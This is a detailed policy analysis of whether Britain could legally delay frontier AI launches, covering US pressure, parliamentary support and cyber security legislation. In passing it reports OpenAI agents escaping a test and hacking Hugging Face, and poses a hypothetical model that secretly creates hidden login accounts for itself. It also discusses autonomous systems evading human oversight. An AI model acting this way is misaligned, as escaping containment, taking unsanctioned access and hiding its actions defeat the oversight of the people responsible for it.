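Parliament could address this by requiring developers to give AISI a model for a fixed period before launching it in Britain. An American request to withhold the model from AISI would then delay its British launch, giving the developer a commercial reason to ask the White House to drop the request. But British customers would have to wait whenever the two governments disagreed.

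The same episodes suggest that Britain cannot protect its access by choosing not to regulate. When Washington cut off access to Fable, Britain had no frontier AI law. It had also signed a technology deal with Trump, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, and dropped the word "safety" from AISI's name. Britain still received no exemption, and Key concluded that the export controls made "no exception for best friends".

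The EU is a useful comparison because it already had an AI Act, although the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules for the most powerful models. The EU lost access to Fable at the same time as Britain and regained it on the same day. Mythos was harder for the EU to get. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the export controls blocked it within days. AISI's closer relationship with Anthropic may reflect Britain's lighter regulation, but AISI also has expert staff and had worked with the company for years.

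Jonathan Reynolds, who holds Kyle's old job of business secretary in Burnham's government, could reply that restraint improves Britain's chances even if it does not guarantee access. The White House might have been less willing to reverse its September decision if Britain had just delayed an American model. That is plausible, though nobody can test it. But when he warned on the BBC on 6 December 2026 that Britain might lose access if it legislated, he spoke as if access were otherwise secure. After two interruptions in four months, ministers should assume they may lose access again whatever they do, and ask how much a hold would add to that risk.

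US pressure would depend on what the United States cared about at the time. In June its main concern was that Anthropic's safeguards might fail, and in September it was that American systems were not yet secure. A British hold would not have made either problem worse. A hold would matter more in a dispute about how foreign governments treat American companies, such as the one over the digital services tax.

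### Has Washington objected to a hold?

American officials do not appear to have publicly criticised the idea of a British release hold. Their silence is weak evidence that they would accept one, because British ministers have not proposed it and foreign governments rarely comment on every idea in a select committee report. They could also have objected in private. The Guardian's sources said in 2025 that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration, which suggests that ministers expected American objections.

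The administration's general views suggest it would object. Its February 2025 warning covered regulations as well as taxes. That month Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening controls on its technology companies. According to Butcher, Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves and recently hosted the signing of a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Burnham, meanwhile, has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international safety standards.

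But the United States can hardly argue that governments should never stop a model. Its June order withdrew a model already on sale and gave no detailed reasons, which made it harsher than most proposals for a release hold. Key quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's view that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime". On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters saw signs that his opposition to binding safety requirements was weakening.

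American rules might make a British hold less controversial, especially if both governments used similar tests. They might also lead Washington to argue that British checks were unnecessary. The White House would probably not mind a hold if AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the same danger, because American officials would have their own reasons to delay the launch. It would be much more likely to retaliate if Britain stopped a model that CAISI had cleared, since Trump's officials would be defending their own test results as well as an American company.

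## Where in Parliament would support for a hold come from?

The clearest support in Parliament for a release hold comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which in November 2026 listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among the gaps in British law. Many more MPs and peers want some form of AI regulation, but few have asked for a power to delay a launch. If ministers stayed opposed, 80 to 90 Labour MPs would probably have to rebel to put a hold into law, even if every opposition party voted with them. The House of Lords could delay a government bill and extract concessions, but it could not impose a hold without the Commons' agreement.

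### What did the committee propose?

The committee worked quickly. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. Announcing the inquiry in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said Parliament could not give AI companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Four weeks after that hearing, the members agreed *Guardrails for growth*, which they published on 18 November. They found that Britain lacked, or had too little of, ten things:

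1. definitions of acceptable harm, and thresholds for risk
2. a legal right of access to models
3. independent checks on developers' safety claims
4. controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally
5. evidence of safety before release
6. compulsory reporting of incidents
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights
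9. rules on liability and redress
10. protection for whistleblowers

A power to "restrict or halt" deployment is wider than a release hold. It could also cover limiting a model to selected organisations or taking it off the market after something went wrong. An MP could therefore support the committee's recommendation mainly for emergencies after launch, and still hesitate to delay the release of a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

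The committee says decisions about acceptable risk must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with scientists advising. Under this principle, the developer would not have the final say and AISI's scientists would remain advisers, so a minister, or a regulator applying thresholds set by ministers, would have to answer for an order to hold a model.

The test for using the power would depend on the government's definition of an unacceptable risk, the first item in the list. Without that definition, a minister would have to argue about which risks are unacceptable in the same week as deciding whether to stop a launch. The power also depends on the right of access, because a regulator cannot justify an order against a model it has never examined. An amendment that created only the power to stop a launch would be shorter and easier to explain to MPs, but ministers would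 struggle to use it.

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI to protect the institute's ability to hire specialists and the voluntary cooperation it gets from companies, both of which its work has depended on. A developer's engineers might well say less to AISI's testers if those testers could block their launch. Similarly, in British aviation, one body investigates accidents and another enforces safety rules, partly so that pilots will speak frankly to investigators.

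But separation would protect AISI less than this suggests. A regulator deciding whether to stop a model would need AISI's results, and the developer would know that. Parliament would have to say which findings AISI must pass on to the regulator and which it could share only with the developer.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has proposed the opposite arrangement. In a policy brief written before Burnham abolished DSIT, it suggested making AISI itself an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would be faster, because AISI already employs the people who understand the tests. But it would risk the informal access that makes those tests useful, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Supporters of a hold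 would have to settle this disagreement before agreeing on an amendment.

### How much weight does the report carry?

The committee's 11 members are seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (John Cooper and Alison Griffiths) and two Liberal Democrats (Charlie Maynard and Joshua Reynolds, who is not the business secretary). Labour members could have agreed the report without any opposition votes, so it is better evidence of what Labour backbenchers think than of what Conservatives think. The report is still significant because a committee with a Labour majority has asked a Labour government for a power that the business secretary does not want.

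Byrne, a former Treasury minister, is the most prominent MP making this case. He presents safety rules as a way to spread AI through the economy, as Starmer's ministers once did with their own bill. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer to Jonathan Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about Parliament's powers, but he does not address Reynolds's real worry, which is how companies and Washington would respond.

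The government does not appear to have formally replied to the committee. Burnham gave a partial answer when Byrne questioned him at the Liaison Committee on 30 November. According to the transcript Byrne published, the prime minister set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. He wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and suggested that independent experts might work inside AI labs. His answer covered several of the gaps the committee had identified, including incident reporting and independent checks, but he did not say that ministers should be able to stop a launch.

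Byrne told Burnham that the principles were "really good to hear" and that they echoed the committee's report. He then asked whether the companies would accept them, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The friendly exchange suggests that Byrne is trying to persuade the prime minister rather than organise a rebellion against him. That is sensible while Burnham's position is still developing, but it means that nobody of Byrne's seniority appears to be gathering votes for a hold.

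### Does support for regulation mean support for a hold?

Neither House appears to have voted on a release hold, so the evidence about members' views comes from speeches, letters and campaigns. A Lords debate on 4 June 2026 is especially useful because peers from every main group spoke about the same question, whether Britain needed a general AI law. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, has the transcript. Seventeen peers spoke besides the minister, and most wanted more regulation, but only three clearly asked for compulsory checks on models before release or for a body that might keep one out of Britain:

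- Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers would require testing of high-risk AI before deployment.
- Lord Taylor of Warwick, who belongs to no party group, wanted a compulsory "clearing house" to vet powerful models before release. He compared it to the British Board of Film Classification, where he was vice-president for ten years.
- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), wanted an independent AISI to advise on whether AI designed by other AI "is safe to use or whether it should be banned in the UK".

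Lord Tarassenko's proposal comes closest to a hold, though AISI would only advise. He was also thinking of a future generation of systems. Lord Taylor's comparison with film classification implies something stricter, since distributors normally need a certificate before cinemas can show a film. Baroness Alexander's proposal would give the government better information about a model but would not by itself let anyone delay its release.

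The others had different aims. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted a single set of principles, and preferably a single regulator, to help the legal profession keep its international lead. Lord Rees, the astronomer, was more worried about failures that spread through power grids and the internet than about a takeover by superintelligence. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, talked about military targeting and doubted that a cross-sector law would suit it. All of them might vote for a well-drafted AI bill, but that would not make them supporters of a hold.

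The same difficulty applies to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Labour MP Alex Sobel chairs the committee, which has six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and a crossbencher. In its September report, the committee called for immediate government action and argued that developers were passing too much legal responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. But its examples include software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause and recognises faces in public places. A hold on the newest frontier model would not affect most of these systems, because they are already in use and many are not frontier models.

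MPs also want action on incidents that a hold would not have prevented. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the science committee, wrote to Narayan after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, published by the House of Commons, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements. The agents escaped before any launch, so the rules that would have helped were those on containment and internal use.

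### How many people has ControlAI persuaded?

ControlAI runs the largest parliamentary campaign for binding rules on frontier AI. In the June debate, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said he was one of more than 100 parliamentarians from both Houses who had joined it. He said the campaign raises awareness of superintelligence and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful models. That call is very close to the wording of Labour's 2024 manifesto, which makes it easy for Labour members to sign. But the call does not specify what the regulation would do, so signing it does not commit anyone to delaying a launch.

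In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This specific request to the prime minister attracted fewer people than ControlAI's earlier general statement, although the two lists are not strictly comparable because ControlAI had much longer to collect names for the statement. A specific amendment that the party whips opposed would probably attract even fewer.

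*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Sobel's bill alongside a similar effort in the United States. ControlAI aims to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, which it considers an extinction risk (*Superintelligent AI*). A hold would only delay a finished product, so some of Sobel's supporters may think it far too weak, although most would presumably vote for it as a first step. The greater risk for supporters of a hold is that ministers treat a hold and a ban as the same idea and reject both by arguing that Britain cannot stop the technology alone.

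### Where do the parties stand?

Labour is the party most divided on the question, because it made the manifesto promise and has not kept it in government. Byrne, Sobel and Onwurah have pressed ministers in the Commons, and Anneliese Dodds has complained about AISI's failure to prevent harm from Grok. In the Lords, Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the promised rules in favour of "a weaker approach". All five are experienced members and none is a habitual rebel. Most Labour MPs have said little about frontier AI and would probably follow the whips unless something forced them to think about it.

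The Liberal Democrats are the opposition party most likely to support a hold. Their 2024 manifesto promised a well-resourced regulatory framework for AI across all sectors. Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for them in June, said Labour had abandoned its commitment without explanation. Lord McNally suggested a cross-party committee of both Houses to examine a draft AI bill before its formal introduction. Such a committee might build broad support for a hold, but it would take months.

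The Conservatives set up AISI and are proud of it, but disagree about what should come next. Lord Holmes of Richmond wants a general AI law. Baroness Harding of Winscombe warned against hurried legislation and wanted a commission like the Warnock committee of the 1980s, whose work led to Britain's embryo research law. Lord Harper supported a short bill requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, but opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Young of Acton wanted no new regulator at all, and hoped to agree transnational rules with the United States. Baroness Alexander told the House that Rishi Sunak had recently advised against Britain moving first. Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, but this position is consistent with his policy as prime minister.

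Lord Watson and Lord Young drew opposite conclusions from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided was too dangerous to release to the public. Lord Watson argued that the next developer might care more about profit. A few minutes later, Lord Young said that Anthropic's decision to give the model to AISI for testing showed that companies have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. His argument has looked weaker since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. White House pressure probably explains why Anthropic did so, but the release shows that British testers cannot rely on a company's good intentions to get access to a model.

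Lord Markham, who closed the debate for the Conservatives, said that overregulation would leave Britain at the mercy of countries with better AI. But he also said that everyone would agree on the need for controls on AI that shares "dangerous knowledge on biological and other weaponry". A hold limited to threats like these might appeal to Conservatives who would vote against a general regulator, especially if its supporters presented it as a national security measure.

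Another group of Conservatives might support regulation for commercial reasons. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, said that technology companies had exaggerated the harm regulation would do. He pointed out that after the competition regulator imposed rules on Google's search business, Google did not leave Britain and promised publishers more control over their work worldwide. This is evidence against the access argument, but a company would give up less by withholding one new model from Britain than by closing an established, profitable search business there. Lord Black's main concern was also copyright, and a release hold would not help newspapers.

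In January, a speaker in another Lords debate complained that the government had promised rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. The speaker argued that companies were preparing for potentially heavy-handed measures without knowing whether they would come (Parallel Parliament). Someone could agree with this complaint and still oppose a hold, since a minister could end the uncertainty by promising never to introduce one.

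The smaller parties would provide less support. A hold would fit well with the precautionary approach to AI that the Greens' 2024 manifesto called for, but the party won only four seats at that election. Neither the SNP nor Reform UK appears to have taken a clear position on delaying models. Reform has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, so it would probably object to another law giving the government power over American technology companies. The SNP often votes against the government, but a hold would not be an obvious priority for the party.

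Some support for regulation comes from regret about the internet. In an AI safety debate on 10 December 2025, recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had once worked for Ofcom recalled that governments, to encourage innovation, had held back from regulating the internet, and that a few large companies had ended up dominating it. Baroness Harding said inaction on social media had led to calls for a ban. Members who think this way may accept some economic cost to avoid repeating the mistake, so they are easier to persuade than members who see AI mainly as an industry to attract.

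### What would the backbench bills do?

The best-known backbench proposal, Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, would not create a release hold. He introduced it in November 2023, and the Lords passed it in May 2024, shortly before the general election ended its progress. He reintroduced it in March 2025. The bill would establish an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in the law, and it would require businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It also covers labelling, copyright and public engagement. A future Parliament could give the AI Authority the power to stop launches.

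Lord Tarassenko's bill was more relevant because it would have made AISI an independent statutory body, whose functions included assessing advanced models before and after deployment and advising both the government and Parliament. He worried that a future government might share President Trump's views on AI and close the institute overnight. But the bill did not come up in the ballot that decides which peers' bills get priority.

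Making AISI a statutory body would be a modest step towards a hold. Starmer's ministers said in January 2025 they intended to do this, but when Lord Tarassenko raised the idea in the June debate, the minister committed only to funding the institute. An institute that reported to Parliament could publish a warning even if the prime minister wanted it kept quiet, and MPs could then ask why nobody had the power to act on it.

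Lord Tarassenko also suggested using "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change an Act of Parliament through secondary legislation. These would let the government respond quickly to a new kind of model. But peers tend to dislike such powers, and in the same debate Lord Clement-Jones, who wants more AI regulation, warned that a different government bill might become "a Henry VIII power grab". A hold with vague grounds and wide ministerial discretion could therefore lose some of its most natural supporters in the Lords.

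### How many Labour MPs would have to rebel?

If Burnham wanted a hold, he could pass it easily with Labour votes. The vote count would matter if supporters tried to amend a government bill against his wishes. They would first need a bill on a related subject, because an amendment has to fall within the bill's scope. At report stage, the Speaker also chooses which amendments MPs vote on.

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024. The Speaker and three deputy speakers do not normally vote, and Sinn Féin's seven MPs do not take their seats. That left 410 voting Labour MPs and 229 others. The number of rebels needed depends heavily on how the Conservatives vote, who had 119 voting MPs.

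| What the Conservatives do | Labour rebels needed, if all other opposition MPs back the hold |
|---|---|
| Vote for the hold | 91 |
| Abstain | 151 |
| Vote with the government | 210 |

If 91 Labour MPs joined 229 opposition MPs in voting for the hold, they would beat the remaining 319 Labour MPs by one vote. If the Labour rebels abstained instead, it would take 182 of them. By-elections, defections and suspensions have reduced Labour's numbers since 2024, and each seat that moves from Labour to an opposition party lowers the 91 by one. The number of Labour votes needed is probably now in the 80s.

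That is still a very large rebellion. Well over 100 Labour MPs are ministers or ministers' aides, who would have to resign to vote against the government, so roughly a third of the rest would have to rebel. ControlAI's list of more than 100 supporters overstates the number of potential Labour rebels, because it includes peers, who cannot vote in the Commons, and members of other parties. The figure of 91 also assumes that Reform UK and all the Conservatives would vote for a new power over business, which is unlikely.

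Supporters might not need to win a vote, though. In late June 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to block Keir Starmer's welfare bill, and ministers then dropped the most disputed cuts to avoid a defeat. Even 40 or 50 Labour signatures in support of a release hold might lead Burnham to offer a concession, such as a consultation or a statutory AISI. But the welfare cuts would have taken money from people in every constituency, who were writing to their MPs. A hold would need some event that made frontier AI feel equally urgent.

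### What could the House of Lords force?

No party has a majority in the Lords, and peers regularly defeat the government. The Liberal Democrats and crossbenchers could pass an amendment for a hold if enough Conservatives joined them, but MPs could remove it when the bill returned to the Commons. Peers would then have to decide how long to keep insisting on it.

The 2025 dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Bill shows that peers will vote against the government repeatedly over AI. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, wanted AI companies to tell copyright owners which works they had used to train their models. Between 12 May and 4 June the Lords voted for versions of her proposal four times, always by a majority of more than 100, and the Commons rejected each one. On one occasion ministers argued that the amendment would require public spending, which the Commons controls, and Baroness Kidron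 had to rewrite it.

The peers finally gave way in June. In return, the government took on a legal duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, but AI companies were not required to reveal what they had used. A year later, in the June 2026 debate, Lord Black and Lord Clement-Jones still complained that ministers had set aside even a requirement for web crawlers to identify themselves.

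Peers had an unusually strong position in that dispute because the data bill had started in the Lords. When the Lords rejects a bill that started in the Commons, MPs can usually use the Parliament Acts to pass it without the Lords' consent after about a year. Those Acts did not apply to the data bill, so peers could have blocked it completely. They still gave way, mainly because most peers think an unelected House should not keep overruling an elected one.

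Famous musicians, publishers and newspapers also campaigned for Baroness Kidron's amendment, and it appealed to Conservatives who would normally oppose new burdens on business. Supporters of a release hold are mostly safety researchers and campaigners, and no large British industry would gain from a hold. A majority of more than 100 in the Lords would therefore be much harder to win for a hold.

Peers might still win something useful. They could ask ministers to report on whether Britain needs a power to stop models, or to publish AISI's findings when the institute and a developer disagree. They could also propose a discretionary power. Ministers would find that easier to accept because it would leave every decision to them, though Reynolds might argue that merely having it could put Britain's access to models at risk. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives peers an early chance to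 try, because it is already in the Lords and the government wants to pass it.

### Does the manifesto promise help?

Labour's manifesto promise would help Burnham pass a frontier AI bill, but it does not force him to introduce one. Under the modern form of the Salisbury convention, peers allow manifesto bills a second reading and do not pass amendments that would wreck them. The convention dates from 1945, when Labour had a huge majority in the Commons but very few peers. Viscount Cranborne, the Conservative leader in the Lords and later Lord Salisbury, agreed that his side would not block bills that voters had endorsed at an election.

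The convention therefore protects a government that wants to keep its promises, but it gives peers no right to insist on a promise that ministers have dropped. The Commons could still reject an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones or Lord Tarassenko.

If Burnham introduced a bill with a hold in it, some peers might argue that the convention did not apply, because the manifesto promised "binding regulation" and never mentioned stopping a launch. That would be a weak reason to reject the whole bill, since a power over releases is clearly a form of binding regulation. But it might encourage peers to amend the power, perhaps by adding a time limit, a right of appeal or a requirement to publish the evidence. None of these changes would wreck the bill, and some would make the hold easier for AI companies to accept.

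Parliamentarians can also use the promise to embarrass ministers. In the June debate Lord Harper, who opposes a single AI regulator, asked why the government had changed its mind. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors best. Her reply reasonably defended the policy for most AI systems, but it did not explain what happened to the promise about the handful of companies building the most powerful ones.

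## Could a hold come through cyber security law instead of an AI bill?

Cyber security law could give ministers part of a release hold. Amendments the government proposed in 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let them stop hospitals, energy companies and other essential services from using a particular AI model, even from its first day on sale. The developer could still launch it to everyone else. The bill has almost finished passing through Parliament, so supporters of a full hold will probably need another one.

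### How far has the bill got?

The bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which require operators of services such as energy, water, transport and health care to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would extend direct regulation to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and individually designated "critical suppliers". Many of the changes will not take effect until ministers make secondary legislation.

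Ministers introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers examined it in committee in September and were due to debate further amendments on 26 October. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. On 28 November, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

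At this point the two Houses are settling their differences over the text. MPs can propose changes to a Lords amendment, but neither House can normally introduce a new subject. A power over public launches would probably count as one.

Frontier AI was a late addition to the bill. In July, senior parliamentarians warned that the bill did not deal effectively with AI, as MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported. Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer who led the copyright revolt of 2025, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. She mainly wanted to find out whether ministers thought it already applied to chatbots and AI agents. The government then proposed two sets of changes, in August and October.

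### What is a vendor-related direction?

On 24 August the government laid 64 amendments that would let ministers intervene when an essential service uses a risky supplier. The amendments adapt the telecoms powers that ministers used against Huawei (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers would intervene by giving the customer an order, called a vendor-related direction. The order could require a water company, for example, to stop buying from a named supplier, limit its use of the supplier's products, or remove equipment it has already installed.

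A Secretary of State or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, could issue the order. The government had not decided which department would use the power when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) wrote *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a memorandum to a Lords committee. If the government chose the Cabinet Office, the minister signing the order would work in the same department as AISI.

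Ministers would have to list an organisation, or its type, in regulations before giving it a direction. They could list organisations that the NIS Regulations already cover, others that carry out an essential activity, and companies whose goods or services an essential activity needs. An activity is essential if ministers consider it essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society.

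UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out two conditions the minister would then have to meet. The organisation's use, or potential use, of the supplier's product in connection with its computer systems must pose an actual or possible risk to national security, and the direction must be necessary and proportionate. The supplier can be based anywhere in the world.

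Much of this could happen in secret. Ministers would normally consult the customer and the supplier, but could skip this on national security grounds, and could forbid the customer to reveal that the order exists. They would have to publish a notice naming the customer and summarising the order, but could leave out anything that might harm national security or cause unreasonable commercial damage. The notice would not have to name the supplier. Martin points out that ministers would also have no duty to send the supplier a copy of the order, although the telecoms law requires them to do so. An AI company could therefore lose its hospital customers without seeing the order that caused the loss.

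Parliament would receive an annual report with the number of directions, the kinds of services affected, and the number of directions that ministers had changed or revoked. The report would not have to mention AI. If it listed three directions to health and energy companies, MPs might not know that all three concerned the same model.

### Could a direction hold back a new model?

Suppose an American developer is about to launch a model that can work alone for days. A hospital trust wants it to read patient records and book scans, and an energy company wants it to manage repairs on its control network. AISI finds that on long tasks the model sometimes creates extra login accounts for itself and hides them.

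A minister could reasonably conclude that this behaviour inside a hospital or power network could threaten national security. Because the power covers potential use, the minister could order both customers, before the model went on sale, not to connect it. If the regulations did not yet cover the energy company, the minister could immediately make urgent regulations that did. These would lapse after 28 days, not counting recesses of more than four days, unless both Houses approved them.

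| Who wants to use the model | Could a direction stop them? |
|---|---|
| A hospital connecting it to patient records | Yes, if the regulations cover the hospital |
| An energy company running it on a control network | Yes, if the regulations cover the company |
| A hospital running a downloaded open-weight version | Probably, because the order applies to the hospital |
| A nurse using the public app on her own phone | Probably not, because the phone is not one of the hospital's systems |
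| A law firm with no role in essential services | No |
| A member of the public | No |

The public launch would therefore go ahead. A criminal could subscribe to the model the same day and use it to attack a hospital that ministers had forbidden to install it. The direction would protect the hospital from a mistake by its own AI agent, but not from an attack by someone else using the model.

The wording also excludes one of the dangers that worries AISI most. The risk to national security must come from the customer's use of the product. If testers found that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, ministers would have no good grounds for a direction, because a hospital using the model to book scans would not create that risk. A release hold would be most useful in this kind of case.

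For essential services, though, a direction could work better than a hold. A direction can forbid a hospital to run an open-weight model, whereas a hold does little about such models. It can also be more precise. Ministers could let the energy company use the new model to search its software for flaws while keeping the model off the control network. A hold would deny the company both uses.

Ministers might try to stretch the power by directing British data centres to stop hosting the model. That would inconvenience the developer, but the developer could still serve British customers from Ireland or Virginia.

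Ministers might get further with a mandatory referral scheme, which the August amendments would let them create through regulations. Listed organisations would have to refer certain purchases to the government for clearance, and the regulations could define those purchases by supplier. In principle, ministers could make every hospital trust and energy company seek clearance before buying a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For those customers, this would be close to a licensing scheme. But DCMS considers voluntary referrals enough for now, and both Houses would have to approve a mandatory scheme.

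None of this could happen on the day the bill becomes law, because the government says it will not use the vendor power until further regulations set time limits for ministers' decisions. It wants these limits because an investigation could delay a contract and disrupt the service that depends on it. They would matter a lot for AI, because if ministers took six months to decide, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

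The bill also has an older and more general power, in clause 43, to direct organisations when a compromise of their own systems would threaten national security. If hospitals came to depend on one AI company, ministers could perhaps list it as a supplier of essential services and give it orders directly, such as to protect its model weights from theft. It would be hard to justify using the same power to stop a launch, because the danger would come from what customers did with the model, not from a breach of the company's systems.

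### What would the October AI clause add?

A direction needs evidence, but the August amendments would not give AISI any right to examine a model. The government's October clause might supply some of that evidence.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office said the government would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks to essential services, including loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring.

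Smith, the critic who warned that Britain was seeking powers over foreign AI firms, describes much broader powers. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies more or less at will, run tests on their platforms, make developers run their own tests, and punish any company that refused.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an AI agent shut down part of a power company's network, investigators would want to rerun the model in similar conditions, and the model would usually be on the developer's servers. Without a right to inspect and test it, they would have only the power company's logs. So even the government's modest aim requires some authority over developers. Wording broad enough to allow this could also allow routine testing, and ministers would decide how far to go in later regulations.

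Smith reads the bill to mean that a developer could be covered as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre used its model, or a product built on its open weights. The developer could be based anywhere in the world, but it would need a British customer of this kind. A developer that sold only to film studios would not be covered. The largest developers sell to almost every kind of business, so they would find the bill hard to avoid.

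It is less clear how readily regulators would designate an AI company. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer, proposed requiring them to show first that a supplier's failure would pose a systemic risk. Serving a single essential operator would not be enough. Under a test like his, regulators could probably designate the developer of a model used across the NHS, but not a startup with one hospital contract.

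Enforcement would be hardest against a foreign developer that publishes open weights and has no British office. It might not know that a British energy company was using its model, and could ignore a fine. Ministers could use a vendor-related direction to make the energy company stop using the model. The two sets of amendments would work better together, because officials could use the October clause to find a problem and the August power to remove the model from essential services.

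The clause still would not be a release hold. Neither Telecompaper nor Smith describes a power to stop a public launch. A developer could be penalised for refusing a test, but one that cooperated could get an alarming result and still launch on schedule. If regulations required tests before an essential service could use a model, though, the developer would have to wait for the results before selling to those customers.

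Most of the practical questions remain open. Ministers plan to consult industry and then make secondary legislation. The Cabinet Office has also said it will work with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services on the details of measures such as near-miss reporting. They will need to decide when an agent's failed attempt to do something dangerous counts as a near miss. Agents sometimes make hundreds of such attempts in an ordinary test.

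The clause is awkward for Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. If Smith is right, the government sought a power in October to make developers test their models. In December Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test and warned that Britain could lose access to models if it legislated. He could correctly say that a test tied to essential services is narrower than a duty to test every frontier model before release. But a developer that objected to British inspectors in principle would object to both.

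### Did anyone propose a real hold?

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer, came closest to proposing a release hold. In August he tabled a new clause that would let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers, and require changes when a system fell short, which could include "suspending or restricting the provision or deployment of the system".

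AISI could use these powers when a model's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services. Unlike a vendor-related direction, the order would go to the developer, and the danger could come from anyone who used the model. AISI could therefore act against a model that was unusually good at hacking hospital computer systems, even if no hospital planned to buy it.

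The clause could probably work as a release hold for cyber risks. The word "deployment" seems wide enough to include a planned launch, although a developer might argue in court that AISI can suspend only something already on sale. Ministers would have to set the notice period, the appeals process and the definition of a frontier system in regulations. The clause would also make AISI both tester and enforcer, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later advised against. It would not cover a model whose only serious danger was help with biological weapons.

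Its appearance on the official list suggests that supporters can fit a hold into a cyber security bill if they connect it to essential services, but persuading ministers is much harder.

In the Commons, backbenchers had already proposed new clause 12, which would have given ministers "last-resort" powers in AI emergencies. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists cyber attacks by autonomous AI and systems that escape human oversight among the possible causes. An emergency power might cover an imminent launch, but it would be much better suited to a model already causing harm.

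MPs did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records three votes on amendments at the final Commons stages on 16 June, none of them about frontier AI. The government defeated even fairly mild additions to the bill, rejecting a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77 and a register of hostile states by 258 to 151.

Peers returned to the idea in September. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported their call for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, and the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The second point applies to vendor-related directions too. If ministers order a hospital to remove a model it uses every day, the hospital needs a replacement. Keeping a model out from the start is much easier, which is one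 reason ministers might prefer to act around launch day.

### What do critics object to?

Smith's main complaint is that the October clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected a single Monday to be the only real chance to examine it. She has a good point, because MPs had finished their own detailed work on the bill in June, four months before the clause existed. They could debate it when the bill came back in November, but MPs usually deal with Lords amendments quickly, many at a time.

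Ministers faced similar questions about secrecy before they added the vendor power. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise clause 43 directions that ministers had redacted for security reasons, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised the exchange again two weeks later, in a point of order recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

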